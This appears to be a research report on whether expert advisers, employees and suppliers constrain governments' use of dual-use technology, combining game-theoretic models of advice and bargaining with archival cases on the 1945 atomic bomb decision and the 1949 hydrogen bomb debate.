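# Do insider technical advisers constrain how states use dual-use technology?

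## What it means for an adviser to constrain a state

Insider technical advisers are experts with recognised access to a government's decisions about technology, for example through a committee seat, a security clearance, a job or a contract. Since the Second World War they have advised governments on nuclear weapons, missile defence, wartime herbicides and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some went beyond advice and tried to stop or limit uses of technology that they thought dangerous or wrong.

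Scholars disagree about how often this works. In *Studying expert influence*, Christensen (2022) describes one camp that thinks experts are gaining control of policy, and another that thinks politicians ignore experts or use them to justify decisions they have already made. Neither camp has much systematic evidence; research on the policy impact of expert communities consists largely of single case studies.

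An adviser constrains a state if the state would have shown less restraint without the adviser. This is hard to establish, mainly because the outcome alone proves so little. A government that shows restraint after an adviser urges it might have held back anyway, because the weapon cost too much or because the press had found out about it. An adviser who seems to have failed may have prevented something worse.

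### The terms

Dual-use technology has both ordinary civil uses and military, policing or other coercive uses. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for managing disasters, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control and export-control specialists now commonly use it for anything with both civilian and military uses, while wider debates apply it to any benign product with a harmful secondary use. A definition limited to armies would leave out police and border agencies, and the widest one would include almost everything, so a definition based on coercive use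 is more practical. AI is dual-use under any of these definitions. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls it the "quintessential" dual-use technology because it applies to so many kinds of task.

An insider adviser need not be a government employee. The physicist Richard Garwin was an insider in the early 1960s, when he sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which advised the White House. The biologist Rachel Carson was an outsider when she wrote *Silent Spring*, the book that set off the American debate on pesticides in 1962. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), an early and rather angry study of American science advice, discusses both.

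A deployment decision is a government's choice to build, field, use, limit or give up a particular capability, such as President Truman's 1950 decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. A statement of principles does not qualify, and a company's withdrawal from a contract does not either, since the government may carry on without that company.

Advisers constrain a state when their actions lead it to make a different deployment decision from the one it would otherwise have made. Suppose a ministry plans to run face recognition on every street camera, its technical advisers object, and it confines the system to airports. The advisers constrained the ministry if it would otherwise have covered the streets, but not if a lack of money would have stopped it anyway. Christensen similarly defines expert influence as the power to move a policy towards what the experts' knowledge leads them to prefer,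 and includes policies that stay the same because experts defended them. Advisers likewise constrain a government when it does not build a weapon because they resisted the weapon's promoters.

Legitimation means using experts' involvement to make a decision more acceptable. William Magruder, the official in charge of the American supersonic airliner programme, cited "the scientific authorities" to support his claim that the aircraft would not harm the environment. When that failed, he appointed new, more cooperative committees.

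### Four channels, and who can override them

Scientific committees have information, but senior officials seldom lack it, because their own staff and contractors supply it in bulk. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their book, Primack and von Hippel say outside scientists are valuable for their criticism and their ability to get a message past the layers of bureaucracy that would otherwise filter it out.

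The Federal Advisory Committee Act, now a chapter of the United States Code, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), limits committees "solely" to advice unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and leaves decisions to the President or a federal officer. A designated official must call or approve each meeting and may adjourn it. Committees lapse after two years unless the government renews them or Congress has set another term. The President must tell Congress within a year how the administration will respond to a presidential committee's public report, but can meet this duty by giving reasons for not acting. The act does not cover committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency.

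An overruled adviser can still go to the press or to Congress. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, explains why so few do. Officials expect advisers to abide quietly by the final decision, and an adviser who speaks out may be replaced by a "yes man". The adviser therefore weighs an uncertain gain now against future influence, which people tend to overestimate.

An ethics board can damage the reputation of the organisation that set it up by refusing approval or resigning in public. How much damage this does depends on whether outsiders are paying attention. The American act defines an advisory committee broadly enough to include any "board" or "panel" that a federal agency uses for advice, except one made up wholly of federal employees or created by the national academies. Officials can therefore hear the advice of a federal ethics board with outside members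 and proceed anyway, as they can with a scientific committee. A company's ethics board answers to the company, and management can overrule it unless the company has bound itself in advance.

Employees have leverage through their labour. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes much of AI workers' success to high demand for a small supply of specialists. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, employees can use voice (objecting from within) or exit (leaving or refusing to take part), and the threat of exit gives voice much of its force. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. But employees influence the state only indirectly. Management can refuse their demands, and if it gives way, the state can hire another firm. The pressure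 may also fade. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence, from outside the academic literature, that large AI companies have since done more military work with less resistance from staff.

A use restriction is a limit that a supplier sets, by contract or by technical means, on what a customer may do with its product. Unlike advice, it can take effect immediately, but it lasts only as long as the customer has no good alternative. A government can replace the restricted product or the unwilling expert with another, which is called substitution. It can insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it do anything the law permits with no further limits from the supplier. In the United States, it can also designate the supplier a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude the supplier's products from its systems on security grounds.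 In September 2026, a federal appeals court let the Pentagon keep excluding the AI company Anthropic on this basis, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, although a judge in California had ruled against the Pentagon in a separate case.

### The test

Each case has to answer the same four questions:

1. What did the government plan to do before the experts acted?
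2. What did the experts ask for?
3. What did the government decide?
4. What else could explain the result?

The approach comes from process-tracing, in which researchers follow a decision step by step through documents and interviews. Christensen lists the steps: the initial preferences of the experts and of everyone else, the experts' access to decision-makers, their attempts at persuasion, the response, and how far the final decision reflects what the experts wanted. A decision that matches the experts' preferences is only weak evidence of their influence, because other people who wanted the same thing may have brought it about.

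Wang (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that judging a cause within a single case seems to require evidence about what would have happened otherwise, and observing the actual case does not obviously provide it. The nearest substitute is a written plan, such as an order, budget or draft, dated before the experts gave their advice. If the government later departs from that plan, there is a definite change to explain, and one can look for rival causes such as cost, an election, military failure or public anger. Without such a plan, almost any outcome will fit the adviser's preferred account.

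The history of American pesticide policy, described in detail in Primack and von Hippel's chapter, is a good test case, though a civil one. In the early 1960s the US Department of Agriculture was spraying to try to wipe out whole insect species. Garwin read Carson's articles and pressed PSAC to investigate. In May 1963 its panel recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides. President Kennedy asked the agencies to carry out the panel's recommendations and then published the report, and federal policy began to move away from mass eradication.

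The panel's success was only partial. While it was still sitting, the department sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, on schedule over the panel's vigorous objections. Commercial misuse of persistent pesticides continued until outside groups had fought it for roughly another decade. The panel itself would not have existed without *Silent Spring*. Primack and von Hippel present the episode as a success for the advisory system, but they concede that without the book the government would probably have kept relying on uncritical advice. The fairest reading is that the panel helped narrow federal spraying and that Carson deserves at least as much of the credit.

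Each case then receives one of five outcome grades:

- Changed: the government dropped or reversed its plan, and the evidence ties the change to the experts.
- Narrowed or delayed: the government went ahead, but later, on a smaller scale or under limits that it would not otherwise have accepted.
- Moved to another supplier: the experts or their company withdrew, and the government obtained the capability elsewhere.
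- No effect: the government did what it had planned to do.
- Cannot be told: nobody can establish the original plan, or another cause explains the result equally well.

This report grades advisers by their effect on the decision they wanted to limit. In the summer of 1966, members of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, wrote a secret report arguing that the bombing of North Vietnam did not work. They favoured an electronic barrier along South Vietnam's northern border instead. According to *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used their conclusions to argue against heavier bombing but failed to convince President Johnson. The Pentagon adopted part of the barrier, and the bombing continued. One leader of the study later told Primack and von Hippel, "I was a dupe." The advisers influenced policy by giving the military something to build, but they did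 not restrain the bombing, so the grade is no effect.

Legitimation needs to be judged separately from constraint, because the same committee can change a decision and also make it easier to defend. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, suggests some signs of how officials are using research. Officials who want to improve a policy follow the research closely and have no obvious interest in publicising that they use it. Officials who want the standing that research confers advertise it widely but keep looser ties to the researchers. Those who want support for a position they already hold publicise research selectively. These signs are useful but hardly decisive. Christensen notes that scholars have had serious trouble telling the uses apart in practice, and that a commission appointed for show may still influence policy.

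### Biases in the record

Much of the testimony about advisers' influence comes from their own memoirs and interviews. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) is about lobbyists, but its cautions also apply to advisers. People exaggerate their influence to impress their supporters, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Decision-makers insist that nobody swayed them. People also remember unconnected events as a connected story. Larger samples do not remove these biases. In a 2024 survey by the journal Nature, 70 per cent of respondents said that governments were not routinely using science advice, but that figure reflects their impressions and does not show how advice affected any particular decision.

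Secrecy probably hides more of advisers' successes than their failures, because a weapon that a government quietly decides against leaves little to investigate. Another JASON study shows how large the gaps in the record can be. In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior official suggest using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam every so often to "keep the other side guessing". Dyson and three colleagues were appalled and began to study the idea systematically, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. According to Kucia's summary in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, they found that nuclear weapons would bring no military advantage great enough to outweigh the political damage.

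The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which was the outcome the scientists wanted, but it is unclear whether they influenced it. Dyson said in an interview for Web of Stories that he did not know whether the official had been serious. Seymour Deitchman, who worked on the barrier study that same summer, recalled in *An Insider's Account* that there had been talk of such weapons around the Pentagon, but could not say which of two senior officials had raised the question. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer a request for the report. Steven Weinberg, who co-wrote the report, writes in *What is JASON?* that he could not explain what was in it while it remained classified. Because there is no known plan to use the weapons, the scientists' effect has to be graded "cannot be told". Grading it "no effect" would be the kind of mistake Dür warns about, in which a researcher treats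 a missing document as evidence that nothing happened.

Research on advisers focuses too much on famous failures. Primack and von Hippel reported that in every controversy they examined, officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and that scientists' public activities had mattered more than their confidential advice. But they had chosen issues that had become national debates, and advice that officials quietly accepted would rarely have led to one. They also lacked access to the confidential files, since most PSAC reports dealt with military matters and were still secret when they wrote.

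Governments also choose their advisers, often people who already agree with them. Primack and von Hippel's chapter on science advisors cites Anne Cahn's work on the fight over antiballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. With very few exceptions, the presidential advisers who supported deployment were those who also advised the Defense Department, and the only Pentagon advisers who opposed it were those who also advised the President. An official who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which advisers to ask. So when a committee agrees with its sponsor, that is poor evidence that either influenced the other.

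Memoirs and friendly appointments can make advisers look more effective than they were, while secrecy and the appetite for scandal probably make them look less effective. The net effect of these distortions can't be calculated, but careful choice of cases can avoid the worst confusions. A historical case qualifies if, before the decision, experts with access went on record either opposing the government's plan or accepting part of it but wanting stricter limits. This test excludes advisers who were chosen because they agreed with the government and those who objected only in hindsight.

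The rule misses cases in which an official drops an idea before the advisers see it, because they would obviously object. Dür describes the same thing in European farm policy, where officials are likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before they propose a reform. If scientific advisers often restrain governments this way, a count of open disagreements will understate their power, and no selection of documented cases can show by how much.

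## What theories of advice and bargaining predict

Government files rarely show what would have happened without the advisers, so it helps to predict where their influence should appear. Some theories from economics, political science and sociology concern what advisers know, while others concern the trouble advisers can cause by leaving or the respectability they lend by staying. The historical record is most useful where these theories contradict one another.

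### Advice that costs nothing to give

Suppose an official asks a scientist how dangerous a new weapon is. The scientist wants tighter limits on it than the official does, and can exaggerate the danger without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the official can still learn from such advice, which economists now call cheap talk.

In the simplest version of their model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the danger. The official decides how tightly to limit the weapon, on the same scale, and wants the limit to equal the danger. The adviser wants the limit to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, b, that both know. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual limit and the one they wanted.

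An exact report can't be credible. If the official took the adviser's number at face value, the adviser would add b to it, and the official would see this coming. A rough report can be credible, though. The adviser says only which of several intervals the danger lies in, and the official sets the limit at the middle of that interval. For this to work, an adviser who finds the danger exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two limits that would follow. That condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths have to add up to 1, only so many intervals fit, and the most messages the adviser can convey is the largest whole number N for which

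2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If the adviser's bias, b, is 0.05, the adviser can convey at most three distinct messages. With N messages, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, and it equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. The three messages correspond to the intervals from 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1. The official responds by setting the limit at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733.

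With b = 0.3, even two messages give 1.2, so the adviser can say nothing credible. Suppose the official expects to hear "low" for dangers below 0.5 and "high" for the rest, and plans limits of 0.25 and 0.75. The adviser prefers the higher limit whenever the danger exceeds 0.2, so "low" now means a danger below 0.2, and the official revises the limits to 0.1 and 0.6. The adviser then says "low" only below 0.05. After one more revision, the adviser says "high" whatever the danger, and the official stops listening. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general condition that b must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four.

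These numbers are upper limits. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model to test the honesty of language models, points out that adviser and official may settle on fewer messages. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof of the underlying theorem and confirmed the result.

Crawford and Sobel show that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences converge, which gives officials a legitimate reason to choose advisers who think as they do. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* grants that shared assumptions may improve communication, but warns that political views may then settle technological questions. The model also implies that cautious advisers' warnings will be vaguer than their reassurances. With b = 0.05, the interval for "very dangerous" is four times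 as long as the one for "nearly harmless". An official should therefore learn most when advisers speak against their known leanings.

With b = 0.05, the three messages cut the official's expected loss by about four fifths. But averaged over all the possible dangers, the limit is still 0.5, exactly what the official would have chosen without advice. The advice fits policy to the facts better by tightening the limit in some cases and loosening it in others. Cheap talk can therefore help an adviser restrain a government that has underestimated a danger, but it can't make a government more cautious on average.

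Advisers reveal more in models where the official can check their evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. If the official assumes the mildest danger consistent with a vague report, an adviser who wants tighter limits than the truth warrants does best by proving the exact truth, because anything less precise produces a looser limit. Even the adviser with b = 0.3 reveals everything. This result requires that the official can verify the evidence and knows that the adviser has it. Secrecy often prevents both, since an adviser without access to the test data has nothing to show.

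Consulting more than one adviser also helps. In a version of the model with several advisers, Lu (2017) found that a decision-maker does well to consult people with small and opposite biases. Even they can't reveal everything, however, once the decision-maker allows for errors in what each of them observed.

### Leaving, and the uses of staying

The adviser never quits in these models, but Hirschman's theory of exit and voice starts from the possibility that people will leave. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaving involves a loss, and an organisation's leaders can prevent members from leaving by choosing a policy they can accept. Using voice also involves a loss, but it gets members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. This implies that experts' objections should influence a government roughly in proportion to the damage their departure would do, so an expert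 who can be replaced within a week has little bargaining power.

An adviser's threat to leave can lose its force, as James Thomson saw while working on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson 1968) calls this process the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked for his views from time to time as the escalation went on. Thomson assumed Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and there was very little unpleasantness. Thomson admitted to enjoying being called his employer's "favorite dove".

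Such people stayed partly because of what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. They were saving their influence for later issues, and resigning would have given up even a marginal chance of preventing something bad. Meanwhile, the administration had some of them promote the war. One White House colleague, a doubter with long experience of Indochina, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations for the war, because doubters seemed best able to soothe other doubters. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet titled *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added.

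This is one participant's account, written during the war, and most of the people in it were diplomats and political appointees. It is good evidence of legitimation but much weaker evidence that the dissenters had no effect, and Thomson concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Thomson also thought officials were especially reluctant to resign in a system like the American one, which has no parliamentary backbench to retreat to. If so, resignation should be a more credible threat in parliamentary governments, at least for ministers. Comparisons between countries can test this prediction.

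### When leaders do not know what they want

Crawford and Sobel assume that the official already has settled goals and lacks only facts. The political scientist Peter Haas thought experts could also influence the goals. *Introduction* (Haas 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a set of policy problems to which they apply their skills.

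In Haas's account, leaders who don't understand a problem turn to specialists, often only after a crisis has disrupted their habits. The specialists explain causes and consequences, which helps the leaders decide what the state's interests are. If members of the community then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. Adler (1992), for example, traced the later US-Soviet regime limiting antiballistic missiles to ideas from American arms-control specialists. Such experts could make a government more cautious in general, which cheap talk can't do.

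Organisation theorists expect uncertain leaders to defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, whereas a more political school expects leaders to defer only when the advice serves ends they already have. Haas's volume drew on both views. Haas reported that earlier studies had found at best slight and passing effects of scientists on American policy, and that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. Unity is therefore valuable, but committees can reach it by agreeing on little of substance. Harvey Brooks, a long-serving science adviser quoted in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, thought "platitudinous consensus" was the greatest occupational hazard of such committees.

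Thomson saw the opposite happen in a crisis. As Vietnam became more sensitive, he wrote, senior generalists took over and shut the specialists out, sometimes judging papers too sensitive for them to review. Optimistic "can-do guys" replaced the pessimists. Both accounts could be right if experts' influence depends on whether leaders have already committed themselves. In a crisis over something new, such as a hole in the ozone layer, leaders have no earlier position to defend. The men running Vietnam policy had already made a series of decisions, and Thomson thought each one increased their stake in being proved right. If so, experts should have the most influence early, before leaders have staked their reputations on the answer.

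### The authority of looking technical

Governments also look to experts for legitimacy, not only information. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) examines regulators who had to decide which chemicals cause cancer. Opponents picked apart the scientific claims behind each rule, and Jasanoff observed that the legitimacy of the final decision depended on whether the agency could rebuild a plausible scientific rationale. Everyone involved had a reason to argue about where science ended and policy began, because that line determined who had the right to interpret the evidence.

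The line between technical advice and value judgment is seldom clear. Officials usually ask experts for judgment under uncertainty, and Jasanoff (2005) argued in *Judgment Under Siege* that such judgment mixes technical and normative considerations. Participants in American public debate rarely acknowledge this and talk instead about protecting pure science from money and politics. An advisory body gains authority by appearing pure, but the public then has trouble seeing that its members have made value choices, or holding anyone responsible for them. For example, a panel might certify the accuracy of a police face-recognition system without addressing whether the police should scan crowds at all. The panel would still have helped to settle that question, because officials could then describe the system as scientifically approved.

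Officials can use the same device against experts whose advice they dislike, by declaring that the matter belongs to ethics or politics, where elected leaders have the last word. Jasanoff interprets President George W. Bush's handling of embryonic stem cell research this way. Advisers who object to a weapon or a surveillance system on moral grounds make it easier for officials to do this, so they would probably have more influence if they could show that the technology doesn't work.

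An official's need for scientific cover might also give advisers some leverage. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that he used academy committees as protection from other bureaucrats and from politicians, and that their backing let him appear more confident at congressional hearings. A committee could in principle ask for limits on how a technology is used in return for its backing. It will get them only if the official can't easily appoint a more obliging committee, so its leverage, like that of an expert who threatens to resign, depends on how hard it is to replace.

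### A bargaining illustration for suppliers

A company that sells a government a product has more tangible leverage. As a simple illustration, not taken from any published study, suppose a supplier insists on a use restriction and the government can respond in three ways. It can accept the restriction and lose R, the value of the uses it gives up. It can switch to another supplier and lose G through delay, retraining and perhaps a worse product. Or it can compel the supplier to drop the restriction and lose K through lawsuits, bad publicity and the wariness of other companies. A government that chooses the smallest loss accepts the restriction only if R exceeds neither G nor K.

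| Restriction costs the state (R) | Switching costs (G) | Compelling costs (K) | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | Accept |
| 25 | 30 | 20 | Compel |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | Switch |

In the first row, the supplier gets its restriction and could have asked for one twice as costly. In the second, it asks for too much. The restriction would cost the government 25, and compelling the supplier costs only 20, so the government compels it. The supplier loses even though its product is hard to replace. Switching would cost 30, so the government would have accepted the restriction if compulsion were impossible. Companies that judge their strength only by the quality of their product will make this mistake. In the third row, the supplier asks for the same modest restriction as in the first, but rival products have improved. The government switches to a rival, and the supplier loses both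 the restriction and the customer.

Acceptance would normally be graded as "narrowed or delayed", successful compulsion as "no effect", and a switch as "moved to another supplier". But a government will readily accept a restriction on something it never intended to do, because the restriction changes none of its plans.

The illustration leaves out a good deal. Neither side knows the other's costs exactly, and a dispute may start simply because one side guessed wrong. A government may also fight a trivial restriction to discourage other suppliers from asking for their own, which amounts to a higher R. The idea also risks being circular, because anyone can explain an accepted restriction afterwards by saying that R must have been low. A fair test requires estimating the costs from facts that predate the outcome, such as the number of qualified rivals, the time a replacement would take and the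 government's legal powers.

### What the evidence can confirm or refute

Several predictions follow from a single line of theory, and the record could contradict any of them:

1. Advice by argument alone works best between people who want nearly the same thing. Repeated cases in which known opponents talked a government out of a firm plan, with no new evidence and no outside pressure, would refute this.
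2. Advisers do better with evidence that officials can check for themselves than with reputation and opinion.
3. Threats to leave work only when replacement is slow or costly. Dissenters who have plainly decided to stay will get a hearing and few changes.
4. Experts change more decisions before leaders have publicly committed themselves than afterwards.
5. Technical objections travel further than moral ones, even when the same people make both.
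6. Governments accept suppliers' restrictions that are cheap compared with both switching and compulsion, and drop them as substitutes improve.

On other points the theories disagree:

- **Crises.** Haas expects a shock to bring specialists in. Thomson expects a heated issue to drive them out.
- **Unity.** In Haas's account, divided experts lose to politics. Lu's model favours consulting advisers with opposite biases, so a government that hears only a united panel should learn less.
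- **Closeness to power.** The cheap-talk model favours the trusted adviser whose aims match the official's. The exit and bargaining theories favour whoever is hardest to replace, trusted or not.
- **Prestige.** If officials need scientific approval and can't get it elsewhere, eminent advisers should be able to extract real limits in exchange for it. If officials can always find another panel, the same eminence will mostly make their existing plans easier to defend.

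## Archival cases: scientists overruled, 1945 to 1973

The American government has declassified many of its minutes and memoranda on nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War, so historians can often check what officials planned before scientists objected. They can also trace which office received a document and when, but it is harder to establish whether anyone there read it. Some important conversations left no written trace. For example, the White House minutes of 18 June 1945, reproduced and annotated in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), show that President Truman and the military chiefs discussed invading Japan and then "certain other matters", presumably the atomic bomb. No known document covers that part of the meeting. In one later account, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy proposed telling Japan about the bomb to induce a surrender, while in another he asked,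 "Why not use the bomb?"

### The atomic bomb, 1945

The government planned to use the bomb on Japan before any of the surviving protests reached Washington. By the end of February 1945, the high command had chosen the Pacific island of Tinian as the base for the mission. On 25 April, less than two weeks after Truman became president, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported to him that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Historians disagree about how much Truman then decided. Burr cites Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who see a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, and Robert Norris, who sees only a decision not to override existing plans. On either view, the scientists had to change an existing plan to use the bomb.

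In May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the mostly civilian Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its Scientific Panel consisted of four leaders of the Manhattan Project, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. By 1 June the committee had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes General Leslie Groves as saying that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the world that the War Department had not decided alone. This is an unusually frank admission that the committee was meant to legitimize the decision, though Stimson, not Groves, had created it.

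Many of the objectors worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely finished its part of the project. Its director, Compton, told the staff the Interim Committee's conclusions, and seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply dated 11 June. Their reply, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), was more strategic than moral. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and no country could control all the world's uranium. If the United States bombed Japan without warning, other countries would not trust it when it proposed to ban nuclear weapons. An arms race would follow, and a country with its people and industry concentrated in a few cities would do badly in it.

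The group therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, then the wartime alliance, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved. If international control proved hopeless, the group thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race before the United States had built up a stockpile. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

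Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a note complaining that the group ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. The museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw the report, but *Why the United States did not demonstrate the bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2017) says he responded to it by consulting the Scientific Panel. Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised its arguments for him on 26 June, after the advisory process had ended.

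The panel had given its answer on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided, and sided with those who favoured military use. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," they wrote. Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that this answered a different question from the one Franck's group had raised. Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to the allies to make postwar control possible, while the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel then disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, although it had just given an opinion on one. The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office.

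On its own initiative, the panel also asked the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb, as well as Britain, before using it, and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. Truman only hinted at the weapon's existence at the Potsdam conference in July. Officials had accepted the panel's advice when it supported their plan, but they weakened this request, which would have complicated it.

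That spring Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach the president through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum. In July Szilard (1945) tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which had 69 co-signers from the laboratory. The petition was milder than his earlier drafts and called atomic attacks unjustified at least until the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them.

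The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how slowly the petition moved. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the bomb, Edward Teller meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Szilard later wrote to a White House official that the petition "may not have crossed your desk".

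The project's managers also asked the Chicago staff for their views. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported to Compton on a secret ballot held that July, in which 150 people chose among five courses:

| Course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring surrender with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
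| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll can support different conclusions. The first two options, both of which involved military use in Japan, drew 61 per cent of the vote. But 85 per cent chose something other than the most effective military use, and only 13 per cent wanted to withhold the bomb altogether. The interpretation depends on what voters understood by a "military demonstration", which could have meant an attack on an isolated base or a small city. Turnout was respectable, at about two thirds of the eligible academic staff, although Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division.

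This case is graded "no effect" because the Chicago scientists did not change the decision. They disagreed among themselves, but agreement would probably not have changed the outcome, since the Interim Committee had made its recommendation before the Franck Report, the petition or the poll existed. The clearest act of restraint that summer was Stimson's insistence on removing Kyoto from the target list because of its cultural importance. This moved the danger to another city, since Nagasaki was added to the list at the end of July. Stimson later cited the Scientific Panel's advice when he defended the bombing to the public.

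### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

Four years later, scientists with far better access opposed a bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Congress had put the nuclear programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, to advise the commission. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States was doing enough. The underlying issue was whether to start a crash programme for the bomb, then called the "Super", on which American scientists had so far done only limited research.

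The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the Atomic Energy Commission's own intelligence specialist. The eight members present all opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb because of what it would be used for. They could not say it was impossible, and thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing one within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

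They explained their objections in two annexes. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed the longer one, whose main passages appear in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. They thought the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", because using such a weapon would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. They argued that the United States could set an example that might limit war by holding back, and that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the shorter annex. They condemned the weapon more harshly on moral grounds, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their opposition was more conditional, since they wanted Washington to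 invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

Truman also received plenty of advice in favour of building the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission was split, with three of its five members opposed and Lewis Strauss the keenest supporter. The commission wrote in its report, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it normally decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but could not settle this question. The Joint Chiefs and Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wanted the bomb, and Teller and Lawrence lobbied for it. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman for a joint recommendation. They brought it to him on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted only a few minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build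 the weapon, heard that they could, and ordered the work to continue. In March he approved a much larger effort.

The advisers had no effect here either. Their opposition helped push the decision up to the president and took up three months, but this probably did not hold up the bomb, because nobody had a workable design until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one in the spring of 1951. Truman did not take the committee's advice, though it may have been basically right, as York concluded long afterwards in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, when the report had been declassified.

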